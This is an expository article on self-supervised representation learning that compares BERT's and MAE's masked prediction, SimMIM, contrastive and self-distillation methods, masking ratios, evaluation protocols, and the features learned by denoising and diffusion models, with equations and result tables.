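# Masked reconstruction and denoising as self-supervised learning: what predicting patches, pixels and tokens teaches a network

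## Self-supervised learning and how its features are tested

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on targets made from the data itself, whereas supervised learning needs labels written by people. The target can be a word hidden from a sentence, a square cut out of a photograph, or the clean version of a photograph to which noise has been added. The main appeal is that labels are expensive, while unlabelled text and images are nearly free. *Masked Image Modeling* (Hondru, Croitoru and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier tasks of this kind from computer vision, including working out where a patch sat in a cut-up image, colouring a grey photograph and estimating the angle of a rotated one. These are called pretext tasks because researchers want the features the network learns by solving them, rather than the solutions.

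The encoder reads the input and outputs its representation. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, write this as $\mathbf{H} = \mathrm{Encode}_\theta(\mathbf{x})$, where $\mathbf{x}$ is the input sequence and $\mathbf{H}$ is a sequence of vectors, one per unit of input. During pre-training, the stage without labels, a decoder (sometimes just one output layer) turns $\mathbf{H}$ into a prediction, and training adjusts both parts to reduce the prediction error. Afterwards, researchers usually keep the encoder, discard the decoder and add a new component suited to their task. A feature here means a property of the input that the representation responds to, such as a wheel, a texture or a part of speech.

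### Tokens and attention heads

Most current encoders of this kind are transformers, which first cut the input into tokens. In text, a token is a word piece. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces, each with its own learned vector, and added a second vector to mark the position in the sequence. Images are usually cut into a grid of patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and a linear layer turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, as *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. An extra token, the class token, corresponds to no patch and collects information from the whole image, so the sequence has 197 tokens. Halving the patch width raised this to 785 tokens and cut the throughput of the paper's mid-sized network (ViT-B) from 312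 images per second to 63.

The tokens then exchange information through attention. From each token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, three vectors obtained by multiplying the token with three learned matrices. To update token $i$, it compares the query of $i$ with the key of every token $n$ and uses the results as weights in an average of the values:

$$\mathbf{y}_i = \sum_n a_{in}\,\mathbf{v}_n, \qquad a_{in} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i^\top \mathbf{k}_n)}{\sum_m \exp(\mathbf{q}_i^\top \mathbf{k}_m)}$$

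An attention head is one set of query, key and value matrices. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, so one can average over neighbouring patches while another links distant parts of the same object. The smaller BERT model and ViT-B both have 12 layers, with 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. In BERT every token attends to both sides of the sentence, while in the GPT models a token attends only to itself and the tokens to its left.

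### Three other ways to train an encoder

Supervised classification is the oldest standard of comparison for self-supervised features. Researchers attach a linear layer with one output per class and train the whole network to give the labelled class a high probability. Caron and colleagues object that this reduces a rich image to a single concept from a list of a few thousand. The loss doesn't require the network to represent the grass under a dog unless grass helps distinguish dogs from another class.

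Joint-embedding methods do without labels and without reconstruction: they make the representations of two altered views of one input agree. In the contrastive version of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, each of $N$ images in a batch yields two views through random cropping, colour distortion and blur. An encoder and a small extra network map each view to a vector $\mathbf{z}$, and the loss for a matching pair $(i,j)$ is

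$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(\mathbf{z}_i,\mathbf{z}_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, $\tau$ a constant, and $k$ runs over all $2N$ views except $i$. The numerator pulls the pair together and the denominator pushes the other views away. The choice of alterations matters a great deal. With cropping alone, two crops of one photograph share a colour distribution, and a colour histogram is nearly enough to match them, which is why colour distortion is in the recipe. It also means that the loss falls when $\mathbf{z}$ leaves out whatever the two views do not share, exact colour included.

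The push prevents collapse, a failure in which an encoder gives the same vector for every input and so achieves perfect agreement but is useless. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves that such an encoder brings both an agreement loss and a loss for predicting the vectors of hidden patches to exactly zero, which makes collapse a global minimum of both. Self-distillation has no pushing term, so it must prevent collapse another way. In DINO, the method of Caron and colleagues, a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network on a different view of the same image. The teacher has the same architecture, and its weights are a slow running average of the student's. The loss gradient updates only the student (a "stop-gradient"). Two operations on the teacher's output balance each other. Centring subtracts a running mean, which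 keeps any one output from dominating but favours a flat distribution, and sharpening does the reverse. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) shows in a model simple enough to solve by hand that a stop-gradient makes non-collapsed solutions possible, and *ViTAMINS* (2026) lists other safeguards, including decorrelating the features and assigning images to clusters. A network that predicts pixels or words does not have this problem, because the data fix its targets and a constant output cannot match them.

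Next-word prediction, or causal language modelling, is the method behind the large language models that generate text. Xiao and Zhu give the loss for a sequence $x_0, \dots, x_m$ as the sum of the errors at every position,

$$-\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log \Pr\nolimits_\theta(x_{i+1} \mid x_0, \dots, x_i)$$

so each word in turn serves as a target. The vector for a word can draw only on the words before it. Devlin and colleagues thought this could be very harmful for tasks that need an answer at the level of single words, such as finding the span of a passage that answers a question.

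### How researchers test a representation

Of the common tests, the linear probe takes the least compute. Researchers freeze the encoder's weights and train a linear classifier on its output. Chen and colleagues treat the classifier's accuracy as a proxy for representation quality. The usual dataset is ImageNet, with over a million photographs in a thousand classes. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) follows a typical current recipe, averaging the vectors of all patches and training one linear layer on the average for 100 passes through the data.

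Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and updates all of them by training on the labelled task. BERT needed only one new output layer for this, and at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's machine-learning hardware, for any of the results that Devlin and colleagues report.

For dense prediction, where every pixel or patch needs its own answer, researchers can freeze the encoder and train a small head on the individual patch vectors. In *UMM-JEPA* (2026), for example, a linear head predicts the category of the object that covers the centre of each patch, out of 80 categories plus background. The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap of the predicted and true areas of a class by their union and averages over classes. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) fits a plain logistic regression to frozen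 patch vectors instead of the usual head trained on altered copies of the images. This gives lower scores but takes so little compute that many settings can be tried for every model.

The protocols can give sharply conflicting results. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) collects ImageNet accuracies for many encoders. The three shown below all use the ViT-B architecture with 16-pixel patches. MAE (the masked autoencoder) and SimMIM predict the pixels of hidden patches, and DINO is the self-distillation method described above. The nearest-neighbours protocol labels an image by a vote among the most similar stored representations, with no further training. The fine-tuning figures come from the methods' original papers, whose set-ups differ somewhat.

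| Method | Nearest neighbours | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 46.1% | 67.7% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| SimMIM | 15.1% | 51.5% | 65.1% | 83.8% |
| DINO | 76.1% | 77.3% | 77.8% | 82.8% |

DINO is almost ten points ahead of MAE on the linear probe and slightly behind after fine-tuning. A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$. The first is +1 for a bright object and −1 for a dark one, and the second encodes the background in the same way. The task is to decide whether the object stands out, meaning that $a$ and $b$ differ. A linear probe computes a score $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$. The scores for the two cases where $a$ and $b$ are equal add up to $2c$, and so do the scores for the two cases where they differ. No choice of weights can therefore make both scores in one pair positive and both in the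 other negative, so the probe gets at most three of the four cases right. The representation contains the information needed for the task, but not in a form that a linear classifier can use. Fine-tuning allows the last layers to compute $|a+b|$, which is 2 when the numbers are equal and 0 when they differ, so a threshold on this value solves the task.

In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested a 24-layer MAE encoder that scored 73.5% on the linear probe. Unfreezing only the last layer raised accuracy to 81.0%, and unfreezing only the half of that layer that processes each token separately gave 79.1%. MoCo v3, a contrastive method, beat MAE on the linear probe but did worse when one or more layers were fine-tuned. He and colleagues describe linear-probe and fine-tuning results as largely uncorrelated.

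A second reason for MAE's low linear score is that averaging over patches dilutes information found in only a few of them. A bird that covers ten of 196 patches makes up about 5% of the average. The attentive probe in the table learns which patches to weight before it classifies, with the encoder still frozen, and this raises MAE's score by 7.9 points and DINO's by only 0.5. MAE's training loss applies to patches and doesn't require a summary of the whole image, so a good part of its low linear score seems to come from how the probe uses the representation.

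Fine-tuning has the opposite weakness, since it can make up for a poor representation. He et al. also trained the same ViT-B from random weights on the ImageNet labels and reached 82.3%, so MAE's 83.6% is a gain of 1.3 points (the gain is 3.3 points for the larger ViT-L). Training on labels alone can therefore account for most of a fine-tuned ImageNet score, and small differences between methods' fine-tuned scores deserve little weight. Training a dense head on a frozen encoder partly avoids both problems, because the labels cannot change the encoder and a single vector does not have to represent the whole image.

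Accuracy also depends on the settings used. Caron and colleagues, for example, saw large swings in both linear and fine-tuned accuracy when they changed the learning rate. The better papers check whether their results hold under different settings. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) compares its method with I-JEPA, an earlier method that predicts learned vectors for hidden patches, and repeats the linear test under I-JEPA's protocol, taking the best of 24 probes for each. With ViT-B, its method still scored higher, at 76.9% against 69.5%.

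### From denoising to masking, and what researchers claim for it

Learning by restoration is older than the transformer. An autoencoder encodes an input as a representation and rebuilds the input from it, but if the representation is large enough, the network can copy the input. *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2008) set a random share of the input values to zero and trained the network to restore the original, so copying no longer solved the task. *Context Encoders* (Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues, 2016) removed much larger regions, up to a quarter of the image, because a network can fill small gaps from neighbouring pixels. In 2018, BERT brought masking to text by hiding 15% of the tokens, and its success renewed vision researchers' interest in the idea. Many masked image methods followed from 2021, including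 MAE, which hides 75% of the patches. *Label-Efficient Semantic Segmentation with Diffusion Models* (Baranchuk, Rubachev and colleagues, 2021) tested the internal activations of diffusion models, which learn to remove noise in order to generate images. With 20 to 50 annotated examples, small classifiers trained on these activations could label every pixel of an image.

One of three claims researchers make for this family of objectives is that they are fine-grained prediction tasks. Pathak and colleagues made an early version of this claim, noting that their network had to predict roughly 15,000 values per image, while a rival task, guessing the relative position of two patches, required choosing one of only eight options. They also doubted that good features require accurate pixel predictions. This doubt is reasonable because neighbouring pixels are largely redundant, so the 15,000 values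 may contain far less information than 15,000 independent values would.

Another claim is that training a network to restore hidden parts of its input yields diverse features, whereas training it to classify may yield only the few features needed to separate the classes. "Diverse" can refer to several properties, including the number of object parts a network detects and how much its attention heads differ, and evidence for one property is not evidence for the others.

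In practice, these objectives should help most with tasks that need fine detail. After fine-tuning for object detection, the ViT-B encoder of He and colleagues scored 50.3 in average precision, against 47.9 for both supervised pre-training and MoCo v3. But supervised training is a weak baseline for such tasks. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review of DINO, cites a test that used attention maps as object outlines. DINO's maps scored 45.9 for overlap with the true outlines, and a supervised network's scored 27.3. DINO reconstructs nothing, so an advantage over supervised training could come from training without labels and have little to do with restoring hidden parts.

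## Predicting masked words and image patches

BERT and MAE both hide part of the input and train a network to predict it from the rest. They differ in what they hide, how much they hide, and whether the encoder processes the masked positions.

### BERT: filling in words

BERT's data generator first picks 15% of the positions in a sequence at random, which comes to about 77 of the 512 tokens in a full-length one. Devlin and colleagues illustrate the next step with the sentence "my dog is hairy". Suppose the draw falls on the fourth token. The generator then does one of the following:

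- in 80% of cases, it puts a special mask token in place of "hairy";
- in 10%, it puts in a random token, which might give "my dog is apple";
- in 10%, it leaves "hairy" where it is.

The target is "hairy" every time. The encoder processes the altered sentence, and an output layer turns the vector at the fourth position into a probability for each of the 30,000 word pieces in the vocabulary. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of chosen positions and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ the altered sequence, the loss is the cross-entropy

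$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}})$$

and the other 85% of positions contribute nothing to it. If the network gives "hairy" a probability of 20%, this position adds −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.6 to the loss. At 50% it would add 0.7. Before training, when the probability is spread more or less evenly over the vocabulary, the figure is around ln 30,000 ≈ 10.3. It can't fall to zero on average, because "my dog is" could just as well end in "brown" or "asleep". The loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each word really occurs in that context, and getting close to this takes some grammar (an adjective fits here, a plural noun doesn't) and some knowledge about dogs.

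The 80/10/10 rule addresses a mismatch between pre-training, where the mask token is common, and later tasks, where it never appears. If the mask token replaced every target, the network would need good predictions only at mask tokens and could neglect the vectors of ordinary words. Under the rule, any ordinary word in the input may be a target, and it may be the wrong word for its position. Devlin and colleagues argue that this forces the encoder to keep a context-based representation of every token. The random replacements affect only 1.5% of tokens, which they considered too few to do harm.

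The rule seems to help mainly when the encoder is frozen after pretraining. In tests by Devlin and colleagues, a frozen encoder scored 94.9 with the rule and 94.0 with mask tokens alone on finding the names of people and places. After fine-tuning on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 84.2% with the rule and 84.3% with mask tokens alone. In *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested only fine-tuned models, found the rule slightly harmful on most tasks and recommended dropping it. Fine-tuning apparently reduces the mismatch by letting the network adapt to text without mask tokens.

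### MAE: filling in pixels

MAE removes the mismatch altogether by keeping mask tokens out of the encoder. It turns a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patch tokens, adds position vectors, shuffles the tokens and drops the last 147 (75%), leaving only the 49 visible patches to go through the encoder. Since attention compares every token with every other, comparisons per head fall from 196² = 38,416 to 49² = 2,401, a sixteenth as many (ignoring the class token).

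Before decoding, MAE appends 147 copies of a single learned vector, the mask token, to the encoder's output, one for each masked patch. It then restores the original patch order and adds position vectors again. Without the position vectors, the copies would be identical, and the decoder would have to predict the same content for every masked patch. The decoder is a small transformer. In He and colleagues' main experiments, it had 8 layers and vectors of 512 numbers, compared with 24 layers and 1,024 numbers for the encoder, and needed about 9% as much computation per token.

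For each patch, a last linear layer outputs 768 numbers, one for each of the three colour values of its 16 × 16 pixels. An image therefore supplies 147 × 768 = 112,896 values to predict. The loss is the mean squared error over the hidden patches,

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{768\,|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}}_i - \mathbf{x}_i \rVert^2$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i$ holds the true pixel values of patch $i$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_i$ the predicted ones. There is a real difference from BERT here. BERT's output can divide its probability between "hairy" and "brown", whereas MAE has to produce one version of the patch. When several are possible, the squared error is smallest for their average, which tends to be a blur.

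In the better version of the recipe, the target is a normalised patch: MAE subtracts the mean of the patch's own pixel values and divides by their standard deviation. The network then no longer has to predict how bright or how contrasty the patch is, only the pattern in it, and a faint texture weighs as much as a strong edge. With the ViT-L encoder this raised fine-tuned ImageNet accuracy from 84.9% to 85.4% and the linear probe from 73.5% to 73.9%. (Other methods replace pixels with discrete codes or with the features of another network.)

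MAE also draws a new mask each time it sees an image, so one photograph supplies many different prediction problems. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026) analyze this benefit mathematically in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*. Kaiming He and colleagues think the changing masks are why MAE needs so few other alterations to its images. Without random cropping or flipping, it still reached 84.0% accuracy after fine-tuning.

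### What SimMIM does without

*SimMIM* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) appeared in the same month as MAE and is much closer to BERT. It replaces each hidden patch with a mask token before the encoder, which therefore processes all 196 positions. A single linear layer, rather than a transformer decoder, turns each output vector into pixel values, and the loss is the mean absolute error over the hidden pixels. By default, the method hides 60% of the image in squares of 32 by 32 pixels.

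SimMIM matches MAE's fine-tuned accuracy, so by this measure it doesn't seem to matter whether the encoder processes mask tokens or whether the model has a substantial decoder. Heavier prediction heads did slightly worse in SimMIM and used up to 2.3 times as much training compute. Switching between squared and absolute error changed accuracy by 0.1 points.

The linear probe gives another picture. Xie and colleagues got only 56.7%, even though they used whichever middle layer worked best, and two of the ablations (tests that change one part of a method at a time) by He and colleagues suggest why:

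| MAE variant (ViT-L) | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: no mask tokens in encoder, 8-layer decoder | 73.5% | 84.9% |
| Mask tokens in encoder | 59.6% | 84.2% |
| 1-layer decoder | 65.5% | 84.8% |

An encoder that processes mostly mask tokens during pre-training receives none afterwards, which is a much larger version of BERT's mismatch. The decoder's depth also matters, because the last layers before the output specialise in producing pixels. If the decoder is too shallow, the encoder's last layers take on part of this work. Fine-tuning can adapt those layers, but a linear probe uses them unchanged. SimMIM feeds mask tokens to its encoder and has a shallow decoder, which is a likely explanation of its low linear score. This is not proven, since the two methods also differ in other ways.

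MAE's design reduces computation by leaving mask tokens out of the encoder. Pre-training ViT-L on 128 TPU cores took 42.4 hours with those tokens and 15.4 hours without them.

Both methods compute the loss only on the hidden area, and this seems to matter. When Xie and colleagues extended the loss to the whole image, fine-tuned accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.7%. The same change lowered accuracy by about half a point for He and colleagues.

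Removing fine detail from the target lowered classification scores only slightly. The score fell by 0.1 points when Xie and colleagues shrank the target image from 192 by 192 pixels to 12 by 12. When He and colleagues replaced the pixels of each patch with a compressed description that drops its finest variations, the score fell by 0.3 points after fine-tuning and 1.2 on the linear probe. Results could well differ on tasks that require a prediction for every pixel.

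### How much of an image to hide

MAE hides five times as large a share of its input as BERT does. Kaiming He and colleagues attribute this to images being more redundant than text. People write sentences to convey information, and most words in them are hard to replace. Photographs contain so much repetition that a network can often fill in a missing patch by continuing the surrounding lines and textures, with little need to represent the object they belong to.

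By a rough calculation, if MAE hid a random 15% of patches, fewer than one in a thousand hidden patches away from the border would have all four patches that share a side with them hidden too. At MAE's actual ratio of 75%, nearly a third do.

In the 2021 experiments on ViT-L, linear-probe accuracy rose steadily with the masking ratio, from 54.6% at the low end to 73.5% at 75% masking. Fine-tuned accuracy hardly changed between 40% and 80% masking, and at every ratio it exceeded the 82.5% the same network reached without pre-training. The reasons for choosing 75% are therefore mostly the higher linear-probe accuracy and the saving in computation.

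The arrangement of the hidden patches matters as well as their number. He and colleagues also tried keeping one patch in every four on a regular grid, which still hides 75% of the image but always leaves a visible patch nearby. The network's reconstructions became sharper, but its linear score fell to 66.0%. Removing large blocks at the same ratio made the task harder than random masking did, and the linear score fell further, to 63.9%.

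Xie and colleagues varied the size of the hidden squares along with the ratio. These are their ImageNet accuracies after fine-tuning, with a Swin transformer as the encoder and images of 192 by 192 pixels:

| Size of hidden squares | 40% hidden | 60% hidden | 80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 81.9% | 82.0% | 82.1% |
| 8 pixels | 82.0% | 82.1% | 82.4% |
| 16 pixels | 82.4% | 82.7% | 82.8% |
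| 32 pixels | 82.9% | 82.8% | 82.4% |

High masking ratios improve results for small squares but not for 32-pixel ones. With 32-pixel squares, hiding just 10% of the image gave 82.7% accuracy, more than 4-pixel squares reached at any ratio in the table. Xie and colleagues explain this by the distance between hidden and visible pixels. The middle of a 32-pixel square is 16 pixels from its edge, too far for copying nearby colours to work well, even if everything around the square is visible. They measured the average distance from a hidden pixel to the nearest visible one, and the best results mostly came when it was between 10 and 20 pixels. On this account, raising the ratio and enlarging the squares both work by increasing this distance. All the results in the table fall within one percentage point, however, so the trend is more reliable than any single entry.

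The best masking ratio for images varies with the kind of image and the task, and is not always 75%. *WaveMAE* (2025) compared 60%, 75% and 90% on satellite images and found 75% the most consistent across tasks. *ICHOR* (2026), which trains on maps of blood flow in the brain, did best at 50% on most measures, where 75% was worse than 25%. In *Masked Autoencoder Pretraining on Strong-Lensing Images for Joint Dark-Matter Model Classification* (2025), which used simulated images of galaxies whose light is bent by gravity, hiding 90% helped classification, while about 50% was better for restoring fine detail.

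### How much of a text to hide

For years nearly everyone kept BERT's 15% masking ratio, believing that hiding more would leave too little context. Wettig and colleagues tested this with an efficient training recipe and found that the best ratio grew with model size: 15% for 51 million parameters, 20% for 124 million and 40% for 354 million. Even masking 80% did surprisingly little damage. At that ratio the largest model evidently still learned useful features, though its predictions were very poor, about as uncertain as an even choice among more than a thousand words. After fine-tuning, it scored 80.8% on MNLI, against 84.2% for the model trained at 15% and 61.5% for one with no pre-training.

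They also noticed that the masking ratio combines the corruption rate, which is the share of tokens missing from the input, and the prediction rate, which is the share of tokens that contribute to the loss. To separate the two, they hid different tokens in several copies of each sentence, so that the network predicted 40% of the tokens in total but each copy had fewer missing.

| Corruption rate | Prediction rate | MNLI accuracy |
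|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 83.7% |
| 40% | 40% | 84.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 84.1% |
| 20% | 40% | 85.7% |
| 5% | 40% | 86.9% |

Results improve when the model predicts more tokens, but get worse when more of the input is corrupted. The setting in the last row uses eight copies of every sentence, so it takes eight times the training. In ordinary masking the prediction and corruption rates are equal, and a high masking ratio works better if the extra training signal outweighs the loss of context.

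This suggests that the advantage of high ratios is largely one of speed, and should fade if training goes on long enough. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, ran that test. They trained encoders of 150 million, 380 million and 1.3 billion parameters on one to five trillion tokens, with more for the lower ratios, which learn more slowly. By then, scores on later tasks had stopped improving. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that includes MNLI, lower ratios were better at all three sizes, which contradicts the rule that larger models need more masking. On BEIR, which tests how well a model ranks documents for a search query, the order was reversed, again at all three sizes. For the smallest model the scores were:

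| Masking ratio in training | BEIR | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 43.5 | 89.5 |
| 15% | 43.8 | 88.9 |
| 30% | 44.2 | 88.3 |
| 50% | 45.0 | 87.5 |
| Random, between 5% and 50% | 44.2 | 88.0 |
| 5% and 50% mixed, separate output layers | 45.1 | 89.4 |

Results from other recent work are most consistent for search. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, compared masking ratios from 20% to 50% and got the best average search scores at 50% for each of three model sizes. *Avey-B* (2026) found that 20% to 30% worked best overall for its encoders, though its smaller model did best on search at 50%.

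In question-answering tests by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, the smallest model did best with a masking ratio of 20% and the largest with 40%. They conclude that no single ratio is best in every case. Park and colleagues attribute the apparent effect of model size to learning speed, because the models were trained on only 100 billion tokens. Chance may also have affected the results, since each combination of size and ratio had only one pre-training run, and both larger models did unexpectedly badly at 30%.

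The best masking ratio also depends on the task in a simple mathematical model. Dong, Wang and Kluger (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations*, replace the network with linear regression, which predicts one hidden value as a weighted sum of the others. If each value is hidden with probability $p$, a given value is a target in about $np$ of $n$ examples, and each of the other inputs stays visible with probability $1-p$. These are the prediction and corruption rates of Wettig and colleagues in another form.

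When the inputs are independent, even the best masking ratio does little better than always guessing zero. If they instead share a direction of variation $\mathbf{v}$, so that their covariance is $\mathbf{I} + \delta\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top$, and $\delta$ is large, the error can drop sharply at an intermediate masking ratio. This ratio is higher for targets more closely tied to the shared direction. That would fit the high ratios used for images, whose patches have a lot in common, although a linear model is very different from a transformer.

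Dong and colleagues therefore propose drawing the ratio at random so that training covers features of different strengths, and they report gains on images and text. Park and colleagues found no such gain from random ratios averaging 27.5%, which performed about the same as a fixed 30%. They got better results by mixing sequences masked at 5% with sequences masked at 50% and giving each kind its own output layer. A single encoder trained this way had the highest BEIR score in the table and came within 0.1 points of the highest GLUE score. With a shared output layer, it fell back to 44.7 on BEIR and 88.9 on GLUE, so at least part of the conflict between the two ratios seems to lie in the output layer, which researchers discard after training.

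## Removing noise: denoising autoencoders and diffusion models

Masking removes some tokens and leaves the rest intact, so it is clear from the input which parts are reliable. Gaussian noise adds a random number, drawn from a bell curve, to every value, so the whole input is slightly damaged. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning*, stress this difference and ask how far removing noise can match masking for learning features.

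### What a denoising autoencoder learns

A denoising autoencoder is a network $f$ that predicts a clean input $\mathbf{x}$ from a corrupted version $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$. Its usual loss is the squared error, averaged over the data and the random corruptions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}) - \mathbf{x} \rVert^2$$

MAE fits this description too, with masking as the corruption and an error that counts only the hidden patches.

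Many clean inputs could have led to the same corrupted one, but the network has to give a single answer. Let $\mathbf{m} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}}]$ be the average of these clean inputs, weighted by how probable each is. For a given $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$, the expected error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}) - \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}}\big] = \lVert f(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}) - \mathbf{m} \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{m} \rVert^2 \mid \tilde{\mathbf{x}}\big]$$

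The cross term is zero because deviations from a mean average to zero. The network cannot affect the second part, and the first is zero when $f(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}) = \mathbf{m}$. The best prediction is therefore the average clean input, which is also why MAE's predicted patches are blurry.

With Gaussian noise this average has a second meaning. Take a single number $x$ and add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to get $y$. The density $p_\sigma(y)$ is a sum of bell curves, one centred on each possible $x$, and the slope of such a curve at $y$ is its height times $(x-y)/\sigma^2$. Summing the slopes gives $p_\sigma'(y) = p_\sigma(y)\,(\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] - y)/\sigma^2$. Rearranged, this is Tweedie's formula, which Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, give for whole images:

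$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{y}] = \mathbf{y} + \sigma^2\, \nabla_{\mathbf{y}} \log p_\sigma(\mathbf{y})$$

The gradient on the right is called the score. It points in the direction in which the probability density of the noisy data increases fastest, so a network that removes noise well has implicitly learned where the data lie.

Suppose the clean value is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and $\sigma = 0.5$. We observe $y = 0.5$. At that point the bell curve around +1 is about 55 times as high as the one around −1, so +1 has a probability of 98.2% and the best prediction is 0.982 − 0.018 = 0.964. By Tweedie's formula the score is (0.964 − 0.5)/0.25 ≈ 1.86, which is positive because noisy values become more common towards +1. With $\sigma = 2$, the same observation gives +1 a probability of only 56%, so the best prediction is 0.12, far from both possible values.

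### Training at many noise levels

A diffusion model is a denoising autoencoder that trains at many noise levels at once. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, describe the standard recipe. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a clean image $\mathbf{x}_0$ and pick a noise level $t$ at random, often from 1,000 levels.
2. Draw Gaussian noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ and mix the two: $\mathbf{x}_t = \gamma_t \mathbf{x}_0 + \sigma_t \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$, usually with $\gamma_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$.
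3. Feed the network $\mathbf{x}_t$ and $t$, and have it output an estimate $\hat{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}$ of the noise.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce $\lVert \boldsymbol{\epsilon} - \hat{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}} \rVert^2$.

To generate a picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

An estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the clean image, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_0 = (\mathbf{x}_t - \sigma_t \hat{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}})/\gamma_t$. The loss on the noise equals the loss on the image multiplied by $\gamma_t^2/\sigma_t^2$, so the two differ only in how they weight the noise levels. This factor is 9 for a lightly corrupted image with $\gamma_t^2 = 0.9$ and 1/9 for a heavily corrupted one with $\gamma_t^2 = 0.1$. Flow matching, a newer method, mixes data and noise in proportions $t$ and $1-t$ and predicts the difference between them. The clean image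 can again be computed from the prediction and the noisy input.

These weights matter because different noise levels train different kinds of detail. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, study a simplified world in which every image has a main part, which depends on its class, and a much fainter part of size $\delta$, which stands for things like background. They leave the image unscaled and just add noise of size $\sigma$. If the class is clear, the best denoiser multiplies the main part by $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ and the faint part by $\delta^2/(\delta^2+\sigma^2)$. With $\delta = 0.2$, a value from their experiments, this gives:

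| Noise $\sigma$ | Main part kept | Faint part kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 4% |

At low noise, the denoiser can copy most of the input and only has to restore fine texture. At middle levels, noise hides the faint detail but not the main structure, so the output depends on recognising what kind of thing is in the picture. At high noise, even the class becomes uncertain, and the best prediction is a blend of several classes. A real diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, showed the same shift from fine to coarse in its predicted images.

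In the simplified setting, faint detail is irrelevant to the class. That assumption is reasonable for telling cats from lorries, but less so for telling two species of warbler apart by their wing markings.

### Choosing a layer and a noise level

A diffusion model has no designated encoder. To get features from it, researchers add noise to an image, run the network once and record the activations of one layer. For classification, they usually average these activations over the image. They repeat this for several layers and noise levels, train a linear probe on each combination and keep the best.

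The middle layers of a diffusion model usually give the most useful features. Many diffusion models are U-Nets, which shrink the image in a series of encoder blocks, process it in a middle block and enlarge it again in decoder blocks, with shortcuts between encoder and decoder blocks of the same size. Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured how many channels (feature maps) were active in each block of a U-Net trained on ImageNet. More channels were active in the encoder blocks than in the middle and decoder blocks, which suggests that the encoder separates structure from noise and that the network starts removing the noise in the middle block. The middle block's features also changed least in direction as the noise level varied. When the researchers grouped images by these features, images in the same group shared textures and overall layout, but the groups only partly matched the object labels.

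Chen, Liu and colleagues got the best linear-probe accuracy from a 24-layer transformer when they used its first 12 layers as the encoder. The later layers presumably specialise in producing the output, as the last layers of an MAE encoder do when its decoder is too shallow.

The noise level matters as well. Li, Zhang and colleagues report these linear accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy |
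|---|---|
| 0.008 | 93.7% |
| 0.023 | 94.9% |
| 0.060 | 95.2% |
| 0.140 | 94.1% |
| 0.296 | 91.4% |
| 0.585 | 85.3% |
| 1.088 | 73.0% |
| 1.923 | 56.2% |

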